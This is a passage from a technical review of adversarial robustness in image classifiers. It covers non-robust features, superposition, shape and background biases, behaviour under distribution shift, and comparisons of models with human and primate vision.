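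**Leaked robust features.** With random labels, an attack can add a trace of an ordinary, visible feature to the image. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the labels, but the attack then shifts it slightly towards each new label, and a network could learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Trained on the random labels, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set. The right comparison for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses, which is the Restricted ImageNet score. The leak could therefore explain a good part of the random-label result, and 23.5% is a lower bound because a deep network might extract more. With the systematic labels, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance,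 and Goh accepts that non-robust features probably explain most of the 43.7% obtained with those labels.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without perturbations. He trained a network for two epochs, until it reached 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training set. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly and trained a new network on the remaining 18,768 images with their wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a model trained on handwritten digits labelled photographs of clothes as digits, and a new network trained only on those labelled photographs recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concludes that a model's wrong answers contain information about the model, and that a new network can partly reconstruct the model from them.

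Engstrom and colleagues agree that the new network picks up the first model's features, but argue that this helps on the test set only if those features predict the true class. A half-trained model may label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green, and a network that learns "green means frog" from this mistake will get some real frogs right. In both experiments, then, the new network learns useful signals from the first model's mistakes. But green backgrounds are visible and fairly robust, so Wallace's result isn't evidence for non-robust features in particular. That evidence comes from the experiment with systematic labels, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

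A stronger version of Wallace's objection is that any large set of images, given the labels the first model would give them, might be enough to reconstruct that model, including how it handles visible objects. The next experiment is evidence against this.

**Attacks without useful features.** Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that changes one network's answer but not those of ten others trained on the same data. Each step moves the image towards the new class for the target network and towards the true class for the other ten. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images. It transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary PGD attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with systematic labels:

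| Attack used to make the training set | Gives the true class | Gives the shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The target network also assigns these images their new labels, yet the new network did not reconstruct the target network. Agreement with the target network is therefore not enough, so the PGD perturbations must contain something more. But the experiment also shows that adversarial examples without any useful signal are easy to find.

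Nakkiran's second example shows how adversarial examples can arise. The task was to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing bugs such as overfitting will not remove the problem. Nakkiran's data support this reply but weaken the claim that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. The original team cites 43.7% against 16.2% as evidence for that claim, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the network relied more on the visible features.

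Nakkiran also calls the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same value on all real images and differs only on altered ones. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust feature can also give a combination that meets the definition, although an attacker can change only the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but note that if the attack had changed only useless parts, a network trained on the systematic labels would fail on the test set. The experiment is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the definition alone would allow.

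### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful to more than one kind of learning. They rebuilt images from the features of robust and standard classifiers, as in the first construction, and trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that use no labels. The three were diffusion models, contrastive learning (which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture) and masked image modelling (which teaches it to fill in hidden patches). In each case, a simple linear classifier then learned to predict the class from the network's output.

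To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieves with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 in ordinary training but 0.14 with the diffusion model, while the ratios for robust features were 0.88 and 0.86. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

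The low ratios have a less damaging explanation, though. An image rebuilt from a standard model mostly shows its unrelated starting picture. A method that doesn't use labels is unlikely to pick up a faint pattern on top of that picture, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly. Ordinary training picks it up because it helps predict the labels.

Li and colleagues also compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a model associates it with a class. The comparison is misleading for standard accuracy. A planted pattern doesn't occur in ordinary test images, so it can't raise accuracy on them, whereas the relabelling experiment found non-robust features that do. The study does show that non-robust features are far less widely useful than the patterns people see, which matters for whether anyone should want a model to use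 them.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The disadvantage is interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

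Few features are active on ordinary images, and the network can learn to suppress the small errors. But an attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1. Raising each by 0.05 raises "dog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, even though the picture contains nothing like a dog.

Gorton and Lewis first tested this in small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both. Nobody can yet control superposition in real networks or measure it directly, so for ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output by combining a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of robust models more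 accurately than those of standard models, which would make sense if the robust models had less superposition.

This suggests a different explanation for the accuracy gap. If superposition gives a network extra capacity and adversarial training removes some of it, a robust model loses accuracy because it can represent fewer features, including ones that people would recognise. Larger networks should then recover the lost accuracy, but Nakkiran's theory that robust classifiers must be more complex also predicts this.

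Gorton and Lewis argue that the relabelling result arises because attacks activate interfering combinations of useful circuits. This explanation requires different networks to have similar patterns of interference, because other networks also learned from perturbations made with one network. Gorton and Lewis measured reconstruction error in their experiments with small networks, so the experiments don't show how much superposition improves classification accuracy.

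### Existence, use and the accuracy gap

One explanation for the accuracy gap is that robust models give up signals that people can't see. This explanation requires three separate claims: that such signals exist, that standard models use them, and that they account for the gap. People often take the relabelling experiment as proof of the explanation.

The evidence that these signals exist is strong. The systematic labels rule out visible features as the explanation for the 43.7%, and Nakkiran's attack rules out agreement with the first model. In another *Distill* comment, Hendrycks and Gilmer reported that models can learn to classify images using only their high-frequency part, the very fine detail that looks meaningless to people.

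There is also good evidence that standard models use these signals. The perturbations changed the first model's answers and contained patterns that predict real labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images, as one would expect if the networks share the same fragile features. It is less clear how heavily a standard model relies on these signals when it classifies an ordinary photograph, because an attack adds them in concentrated form.

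The experiments do not show that these signals account for the accuracy gap. A score of 43.7% does not mean that non-robust features supply 43.7 points of standard accuracy, because the same photograph can contain both robust and non-robust evidence for its class. Losing the non-robust evidence causes an error only if the remaining evidence is not enough to identify the class. In these experiments, the standard and robust models differed by only 4.4 points in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

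Ilyas and colleagues themselves show that the cost can be large or zero. In their theoretical model, two classes have normally distributed features with opposite means, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. Robust training learns the correct means but overestimates the noise. Where a feature's true variance is σ², the robust classifier behaves as if it were

$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac12\sigma^2 + \tfrac1\lambda + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac14\sigma^4}$$

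where 1/λ grows with the budget. The formula holds for small enough budgets, in a slightly simplified version of the problem.

Suppose one feature is faint but precise, with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, and another is strong but noisy, with mean 1.5 and variance 1. If 1/λ is 0.1, the robust classifier uses a variance of 0.137 for the faint feature and 1.19 for the strong one. Since the classifier divides each mean by the variance, the faint feature's weight falls from 20 to about 1.5, while the strong one's falls only from 1.5 to about 1.3. Standard accuracy drops from 99.4% to 95.7%.

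In another of their examples, one feature separates the classes perfectly and by a wide margin. Standard training still puts weight on a second, fragile feature because it helps predict the label. An adversarially trained classifier ignores the fragile feature and is still perfectly accurate.

The training experiments suggest that photographs fall somewhere in between. Better training data closed about three-fifths of the gap for one architecture, so robust signals could replace much of the accuracy that network had lost. Non-robust features may still explain why the original gap appeared, if standard models had been using them as an easier alternative. They could also explain some of the remaining gap. A direct test would identify which signals determine the standard model's answers on the images that only it gets right. The experiments above measured accuracy over whole test sets instead.

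### Error or discovery

Ilyas and colleagues see no mistake when a model gets more test images right by using a signal that no person can see. In their view, the model did what it was trained to do, and the signal counts as non-robust only under a measure of similarity that people chose. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that noise-like patterns do not capture what the images are about.

Similar disagreements occur in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Davis (2024) calls an unnoticed high-frequency pattern "fair game" as far as predictive accuracy is concerned, and blames whoever wrote the test if it didn't specify the behaviour people wanted. Davis still considers such patterns a danger, because a model that is right on almost all natural inputs may be badly wrong on inputs selected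 by a powerful search.

The essay quotes a 2018 exchange on whether training can remove the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep leaving "weird squiggles" in what models learn, and thought that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. The essay leans towards Christiano's view.

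In the comments, Wei Dai objects that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a model rely less on particular features. It also requires someone to specify in advance which changes an attacker may make, and to assume that none of them alters the correct label. Another commenter replies that very large vision models already depend less on fine detail. Dai suspects that deliberate changes to their training and design might explain this as much as their size does.

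Experiments can partly answer whether the signals an image classifier uses come from the objects or from the way the dataset was collected. Suppose most cat pictures in a dataset came from one website and most dog pictures from another, and the two sites compressed their files differently. The compression would leave an invisible pattern that predicts the label on the test set but not in pictures from other sources. Fine fur texture might be just as hard to see at a glance and just as easy for an attack to reverse, but it belongs to the animal. Researchers could distinguish the two signals by testing the model on pictures from new cameras and websites, or by photographing different animals with the same camera against the same background. The CIFAR-10.1 result is only weak evidence here, because the CIFAR-10.1 images come from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10 and could share its quirks.

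Whether a classifier should use patterns that people can't see also depends on what the label means. If "cat" means whatever people would call a cat on seeing the picture, an invisible pattern can at best be correlated with the answer. If the label comes from something other than a person's judgement of the image, such as a biopsy result for a medical scan, a pattern that no doctor has noticed could be a newly discovered sign of disease.

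## Tests on changed images: whether robust models use fewer shortcuts

If adversarial training removes shortcuts, robust models should lose less accuracy than standard models when a shortcut stops working. Researchers can test this by changing images so that a signal, such as texture or background, no longer matches the correct label. Robust models' lower standard accuracy complicates the comparison, because a model that is worse at recognising images in general will also do worse on changed images, whichever signals it uses.

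### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. A style-transfer program makes it by keeping the layout of the first picture while matching the texture statistics of the second. The test set has 1,280 such images from 16 broad classes. A model's shape bias is the number of images to which it gives the shape's class, divided by the number to which it gives either the shape's or the texture's class. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 0.21, according to Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

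Robust models follow the shape much more often. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper tested standard and robust ImageNet models on cue-conflict images and 16 other sets of altered pictures. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, with robust versions trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The first row shows accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the others use only the 16 broad classes, which makes the task easier.

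| Test images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | Transformer, standard | Transformer, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ImageNet | 75.8% | 63.9% | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| Cue-conflict (shape's class) | 17.4% | 43.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 63.8% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 60.5% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Repainted in another style | 34.4% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 48.8% |
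| Rotated | 73.9% | 64.1% | 81.4% | 70.7% |
| Random noise | 38.0% | 26.3% | 55.6% | 40.5% |
| Fine detail only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 69.8% | 37.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% |

The share of cue-conflict images labelled by shape more than doubles for the ResNet-50 and nearly doubles for the transformer. Two other convolutional networks gave similar results, and so did training with an ℓ2 budget. The standard and robust transformers came from different teams, so some of the differences between them may come from their training recipes.

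Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift in terms of spatial frequency. Texture consists mostly of fine, high-frequency detail, which a small perturbation can change, while overall shape depends on low frequencies. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to fine detail, so it relies more on shape. They also argue that robust models do worst on images whose mix of frequencies differs most from that of ordinary photographs. These would include low-contrast images.

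The loss at low contrast may have a simpler cause. A robust model has learned to ignore small differences in pixel values, and reducing the contrast makes every difference small. At a twentieth of the original contrast, a difference of 100 levels across an edge shrinks to five, barely more than the four levels by which an attack can change each pixel. The model then ignores much of the object, as it would ignore an attack's changes.

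### Doubts about the cue-conflict test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the test can show a preference for shape where there is none. They identify three problems:

- Style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly, and often leaves one of them almost unrecognisable.
- Shape bias is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.
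- The test ignores answers outside its own classes. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test may count the answer as "cat".

The ratio cannot explain the results in the table, because the share of images labelled by shape rose in absolute terms. Restricting the choice to 16 classes could explain some of the increase. Standard convolutional networks recognised the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average when Kim and colleagues let them choose from all 1,000 classes, compared with 20% under the restricted scoring.

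The replacement test shows shapes and textures in separate images, using ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. A model scores 1 if the correct class is its first choice among all classes, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. Kim and colleagues compared twelve robust ResNet-50s with a standard one. On cue-conflict images, the robust models shifted strongly towards shape (p = 0.00005). On the new images, they did not shift significantly (p = 0.489), and they were no better than the standard model at recognising either shapes or textures.

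These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The new test measures how well a model recognises a shape or texture on its own, while the cue-conflict test measures which one it follows when the two conflict. A robust model could be no better at recognising shapes and still follow them more often because it responds less strongly to the competing texture. The sketch results fit this explanation, since sketches contain little of the original texture and robust training left accuracy on them almost unchanged. The ResNet-50's improvement on silhouettes doesn't fit as well.

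Standard models may also depend on texture less than the cue-conflict test implies. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% after they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as eyes or wheels, it kept only 28%. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

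The smoothing filter left about half of the texture by the study's own measures, so the 80% figure understates how much the network relies on texture. But the result for the finer grid suggests that "texture" in the cue-conflict literature includes a good deal of local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe but without adversarial examples kept 62% of its accuracy on the finer grid, so better standard training can also reduce dependence on local detail.

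Texture is not always a shortcut, since a leopard's spots, for example, are a real feature of the animal. A stronger preference for shape is an improvement only if it helps the model classify images it would otherwise get wrong.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Models with a stronger shape bias had lower accuracy on ImageNet and on two close relatives of its test set. Among the robust models, performance on sketches, cartoons and other renditions was best at a shape bias of about 0.5 and was lower above and below that value. Across all 48 models, none of the biases they measured, including shape bias, predicted performance on every kind of test. They caution that the robust models shared almost all their training settings, which makes it hard to say what caused the pattern.

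### Backgrounds

Backgrounds are a clearer example of a shortcut. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that robust models often rely on backgrounds more than standard models do.

Adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two species of bird. A wing marking always identifies the species, but it shifts pixel values by only six levels, up for one species and down for the other. The background shifts them by 40 levels and matches the species in 90% of photographs. A standard classifier can use the marking and always be right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of eight levels can turn a marking of +6 into −2, but can reduce the background signal only from 40 to 32. Adversarial training therefore teaches the classifier to use the background, which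 gives 90% accuracy with or without an attack. On photographs with random backgrounds, the standard classifier would still always be right, but the robust one would be right only half the time.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the relative strength of the two signals is crucial. If the marking were 20 levels strong, the attacker couldn't reverse it, and the robust classifier could use it too. If the background signal were as weak as the marking, the attacker could reverse both, and switching to the background wouldn't help.

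An ℓ2 budget can favour using the background even when the object and background signals are equally strong, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. Suppose each signal is +1 or −1, and a classifier adds them. When both are +1, the smallest change that reduces the total to zero lowers each by 1, which has an ℓ2 length of about 1.41. Reducing the object signal alone to zero takes a length of only 1. With a budget of 1.2, a classifier that uses only the object always fails under attack, while one that uses both is right whenever the background agrees with the object. An ℓ∞ attacker with the same budget could lower both signals by 1.2, so the background would provide no protection.

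Moayeri and colleagues derive this difference for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. If the model has weights θ, its expected squared error under attack is

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

where σ_θ² is the squared error on unaltered inputs. The last term penalises large weights. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the straight-line length of the list of weights; for an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between object and background reduces the length to about 0.71 but leaves the sum at 1. An ℓ2 attack therefore rewards spreading weight onto the background, whereas an ℓ∞ attack doesn't unless the background signal is stronger.

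The experiments used twenty robust ResNets, which covered two network sizes, two norms and five budgets for each norm. Two of the datasets paste objects onto new backgrounds:

- **ImageNet-9** has nine broad classes. The background gap is the accuracy with a background from another picture of the same class, minus the accuracy with a background from a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the standard models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did.
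- **Waterbirds** puts land birds and water birds on land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained a new last layer on these images. The drop in accuracy on mismatched images was larger than for the standard network of the same size in all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models.

On ImageNet-9, a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced the originals, and a robust one lost 18.9%. The robust model's ℓ2 budget was 5, enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 image by about 3.3 on the 0 to 255 scale.

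Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the rest of the image and compared the effects on accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, models trained with larger budgets became less sensitive to the object relative to the background under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this happened only under ℓ2. The researchers suggest that with so many classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background fit the wrong class. Background signals would then be weaker relative to the budget, so ℓ∞ training would be less likely to favour them.

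Lower accuracy could explain part of these results. *Noise or Signal*, which introduced ImageNet-9, concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, according to *Corner Cases* (2025). Robust models are less accurate, so they might rely more on backgrounds even if training on attacks had no other effect. Moayeri and colleagues compared them with only two standard models, too few to separate the two explanations. But lower accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, because ℓ∞ training also lowers standard accuracy and it increased background reliance in fewer models.

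### Exceptions at small budgets

Training against an ℓ∞ attack can also make a model rely *less* on the background. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study linear classifiers with one object feature and one background feature. The object feature points to the correct class on average, whatever the background, while the background matches the class in only part of the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they train a classifier on ordinary data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result. They then test both classifiers on data in which the background matches the class half the time.

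They found that small ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on this balanced test in two situations:

1. The background matches the label only moderately often in training. The improvement then occurs across a wide range of conditions.
2. The background almost always matches, but the object feature separates the classes more clearly than the background does.

If the background almost always matches and is also the clearer signal, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduce accuracy on the balanced test. In the calculations, ℓ2 perturbations generally reduced it in the other cases too.

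A rough calculation shows why. Suppose both features have a typical strength of 1, and the background matches the label 60% of the time. The background's average strength towards the correct label is then only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.01 lowers this by 5% but lowers the object signal by only 1%, so the second classifier shifts its weight towards the object. If the background matches 95% of the time, its average strength is 0.9 and the perturbation lowers it by about 1.1%, almost the same proportion as for the object. Which feature gains weight then depends mainly on which is stronger. An ℓ2 attacker uses most of the allowed perturbation on the feature with the greatest weight, which is often the object, so the object signal loses more.

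The perturbation in these calculations was 0.01, while feature strengths ranged from 0.5 to 3. Standard adversarial training gave similar results, but again only on artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure how clearly an object or background separates the classes in photographs. The exceptions are at least compatible with the earlier experiments, in which only about half of the ℓ∞ models relied on backgrounds more than standard models did. The gaps in those experiments grew almost steadily with the budget, so the models without a larger gap were probably trained with small budgets.

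### Standard accuracy and accuracy under shift

Someone choosing a model for new conditions usually cares more about its overall accuracy there than about which signals it uses. Standard accuracy is a fairly good guide to that overall accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper report a rank correlation of 0.79, across their 48 ResNet-50s, between ImageNet accuracy and the average over other benchmarks, which include newly collected photographs, corrupted images, sketches and cartoons. The average excludes attacked images and images repainted in artistic styles.

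Among standard models, accuracy on a shifted test set tends to rise roughly linearly with standard accuracy. A robust model may therefore score below a standard one on the shifted test only because its standard accuracy is lower. It is fairer to compare the robust model with a standard model of equal standard accuracy, an approach that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) helped to establish.

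Gavrikov and colleagues' results include a nearly matched pair, a standard ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet and a robust WideResNet-50-2 with 68.4%:

| Test images | Standard ResNet-18 | Robust WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict (shape's class) | 19.6% | 44.9% |
| Silhouettes | 41.9% | 63.8% |
| Sketches | 59.0% | 61.9% |
| Rotated | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Random noise | 34.2% | 25.9% |
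| Reduced contrast | 71.9% | 33.1% |
| Average of all 17 altered sets | 51.0% | 55.4% |

The robust model is therefore above the line for some shifts and well below it for others. Its higher average depends on which tests the researchers included, and it has almost seven times as many weights as the ResNet-18. A standard WideResNet-50-2 averages 57.3%, so robust training lowered this network's average by 1.9 points and its ImageNet accuracy by 8.6. It lowered the small transformer's average by 8.3 points and its ImageNet accuracy by 9.6. The convolutional network seems to have lost accuracy that was of little use on these altered images, but the transformer lost accuracy that also helped on them.

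Moayeri and colleagues compared their models on two further tests. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test images with corruptions such as noise and blur. ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for standard and robust models, while the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for robust models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that robust models lose a larger share of their accuracy than standard models do only when a change in the images breaks the link between background and label.

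The ratio adjusts imperfectly for lower standard accuracy. Suppose a standard model scores 76% on ImageNet and 36% on ObjectNet, and weaker standard models lose one point on ObjectNet for every point they lose on ImageNet. A standard model with 63% on ImageNet would then score 23% on ObjectNet, for a ratio of 0.37 instead of 0.47. The ratio could therefore fall without any change in how a model uses backgrounds. Rotation might also lower it, since the robust ResNet-50 in the first table lost ten points on rotated pictures.

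The constant ratio for ImageNet-C is an average, so it can hide large gains on some corruptions and large losses on others. A developer who expects fog or dim light should worry about the sharp drop in accuracy at low contrast, even if the model does well on other corruptions.

Gavrikov and Keuper's results also suggest that some of the fine detail robust models ignore is useful. Models that could classify at least some images from fine detail (high frequencies) alone tended to do better on ordinary, corrupted and redrawn images, although the benefit levelled off. Robust models had almost no such ability. The researchers warn that shortcuts in the datasets might explain the link, but think it unlikely that so many different test sets share the same ones. That argument is stronger for sketches and cartoons than for altered ImageNet pictures, which could preserve quirks of the original collection.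 Even the model best at using fine detail recognised only about 9% of images from it alone.

### Reuse on new tasks

Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a different task, for example by replacing its last layer and training only the new one. This process, called transfer learning, is another way to test whether a robust model's lower ImageNet accuracy reflects worse features in general.

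According to Moayeri and colleagues, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) found that robust models often did better than standard ones after being adapted to new tasks, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Some of the accuracy lost in robust training must then be specific to ImageNet, or at least less useful elsewhere than what the model learns instead. Someone choosing a model to adapt can therefore make the wrong choice by looking only at ImageNet accuracy.

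The Waterbirds experiment used the same procedure, with fixed networks and a new last layer, but the robust features made the background problem worse. This is compatible with better transfer, because relying on the background raises measured accuracy when the background predicts the label in both the training and test images of the new task. Better transfer therefore doesn't imply that a model uses fewer shortcuts.

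The advantage may also have shrunk since 2020. Developers now often start from networks trained on far larger image collections, and these use different signals from the older ImageNet models. On Kim and colleagues' new test, two families of such networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, showed a clear preference for shape without adversarial training.

### How the budget selects shortcuts

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on shortcuts made of faint, fine detail, and probably less on some genuine texture cues too. Most background cues are too strong for perturbations within the attack budget to erase, so the model can still use them. It may rely on them more when the object's own cues are weak.

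A shortcut can raise robust accuracy, just as it can raise standard accuracy, when the test images come from the same source as the training data. Moayeri and colleagues slightly raised one colour channel in CIFAR-10 images, usually red for five of the classes and usually green for the other five. The more reliably the colour matched the class in the training images, the higher the models' accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same colour pattern.

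Moayeri and colleagues cite an example from medicine, where pneumonia classifiers relied on hospital-specific markers. If such a marker is a bright label in the corner of an X-ray, it may differ from its surroundings by more than a hundred brightness levels. No attack within a budget of 8/255 could remove it, so a robust model could still rely on it and fail at another hospital.

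## Comparisons with human vision

Testing a classifier on altered images shows which signals it depends on, but not whether people depend on the same ones. To find that out, researchers compare models with human observers or with recordings from monkeys' brains. If standard models have gained accuracy by moving away from human vision, and adversarial training moves them back, then part of the accuracy that robust models lose probably came from signals people don't use, but both premises need evidence.

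Human alignment can mean matching the labels people choose, the errors they make, the image regions they use or the responses of cells in the visual system. These measures often rank models differently, so calling one model more human-like than another means little without naming the measure.

### Finding the image regions that matter to people

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, took their human data from two games. In Clicktionary, one player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. In ClickMe, a neural network replaces the second player. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet images, compared with 200 for Clicktionary. A pixel's importance is the probability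 that a player clicked it. On animals, people mostly marked parts of the face, and on other objects they marked the parts that make them usable, such as the blade of a shovel.

To get a model's map of the same image, Fel and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output. Adversarial attacks use almost the same gradients. They then ranked the pixels in both maps by importance and calculated the correlation between the rankings. Maps from two random halves of the players have a correlation of 0.66, so they divided each model's correlation by that number. A raw correlation of 0.25, for example, becomes an alignment of 38%.

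A model can score fairly well without finding the object, because people tend to click near the middle of a picture. Only 42 of the 84 models in the study matched the individual human maps better than the average of all those maps did, even though that average is the same for every photograph.

Importance maps also show only which region affects the answer, not what the model detects there, as Fel (2024) points out in *Sparks of Explainability*. A classifier could rely entirely on a cat's face and still use an invisible pattern in the fur that an attack can reverse. Agreement with humans on which regions matter therefore doesn't rule out reliance on non-robust features.

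### Whether more accurate models are less human-like

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, was the best match among the 84 models, with an alignment of 38%. More accurate models did worse. A ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet reached only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which has 63% accuracy.

Fel and colleagues also tested how people and models use the important regions. They showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels were visible against a background of noise. Each person had 550 milliseconds to view a picture and report whether it contained an animal. The models did the same task, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. Again, the more accurate models tended to resemble people less, and BagNet33 was the closest match.

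Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to several hundred models and added recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a brain region involved in recognising objects. On a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels for one picture, 111 of the models, or 30%, were about as accurate as people. To compare a model with the brain, researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the activity of brain cells from the model's internal responses, then test it on other recordings. On three measures, alignment first rose with accuracy and then fell:

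| What the model has to match | Whose data | Model at the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Responses of brain cells to whole images | Monkeys | VOneGRCNN-52e, with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet |
| Activity as the animal fixates different parts of an image | Monkeys | TResNet, a faster version of a standard residual network |
| Importance maps from ClickMe | People | An adversarially trained wide ResNet-50 |

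On the first measure, the best models at the turning point explained about half of the variation in the recordings, and more accurate models explained less. EVA-02, a 2023 model that is more accurate than people, predicted the monkeys' brain activity about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

An accuracy of 70% is not high, and the leading robust models exceed it. If higher accuracy itself made models less like the primate visual system, the robust models would be past the turning point too.

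But comparisons across existing models can't show that accuracy is the cause, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, architecture and training data. Linsley and colleagues looked for design choices that would explain the differences in how well the more accurate models predicted the recordings, and found none. Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch in importance maps. Models may have become better than people at the task, or they may have learned shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels are noisy. The importance maps of transformers often highlight watermarks and backgrounds, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

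### Which pictures people and models get wrong

More accurate models look more like people when the comparison uses labels and errors. Linsley and colleagues cite several studies in which models' decisions, and even their patterns of errors, came to resemble those of people as accuracy improved.

The usual measure is error consistency. Two observers who are both right on most images will agree on most images even if they have nothing else in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

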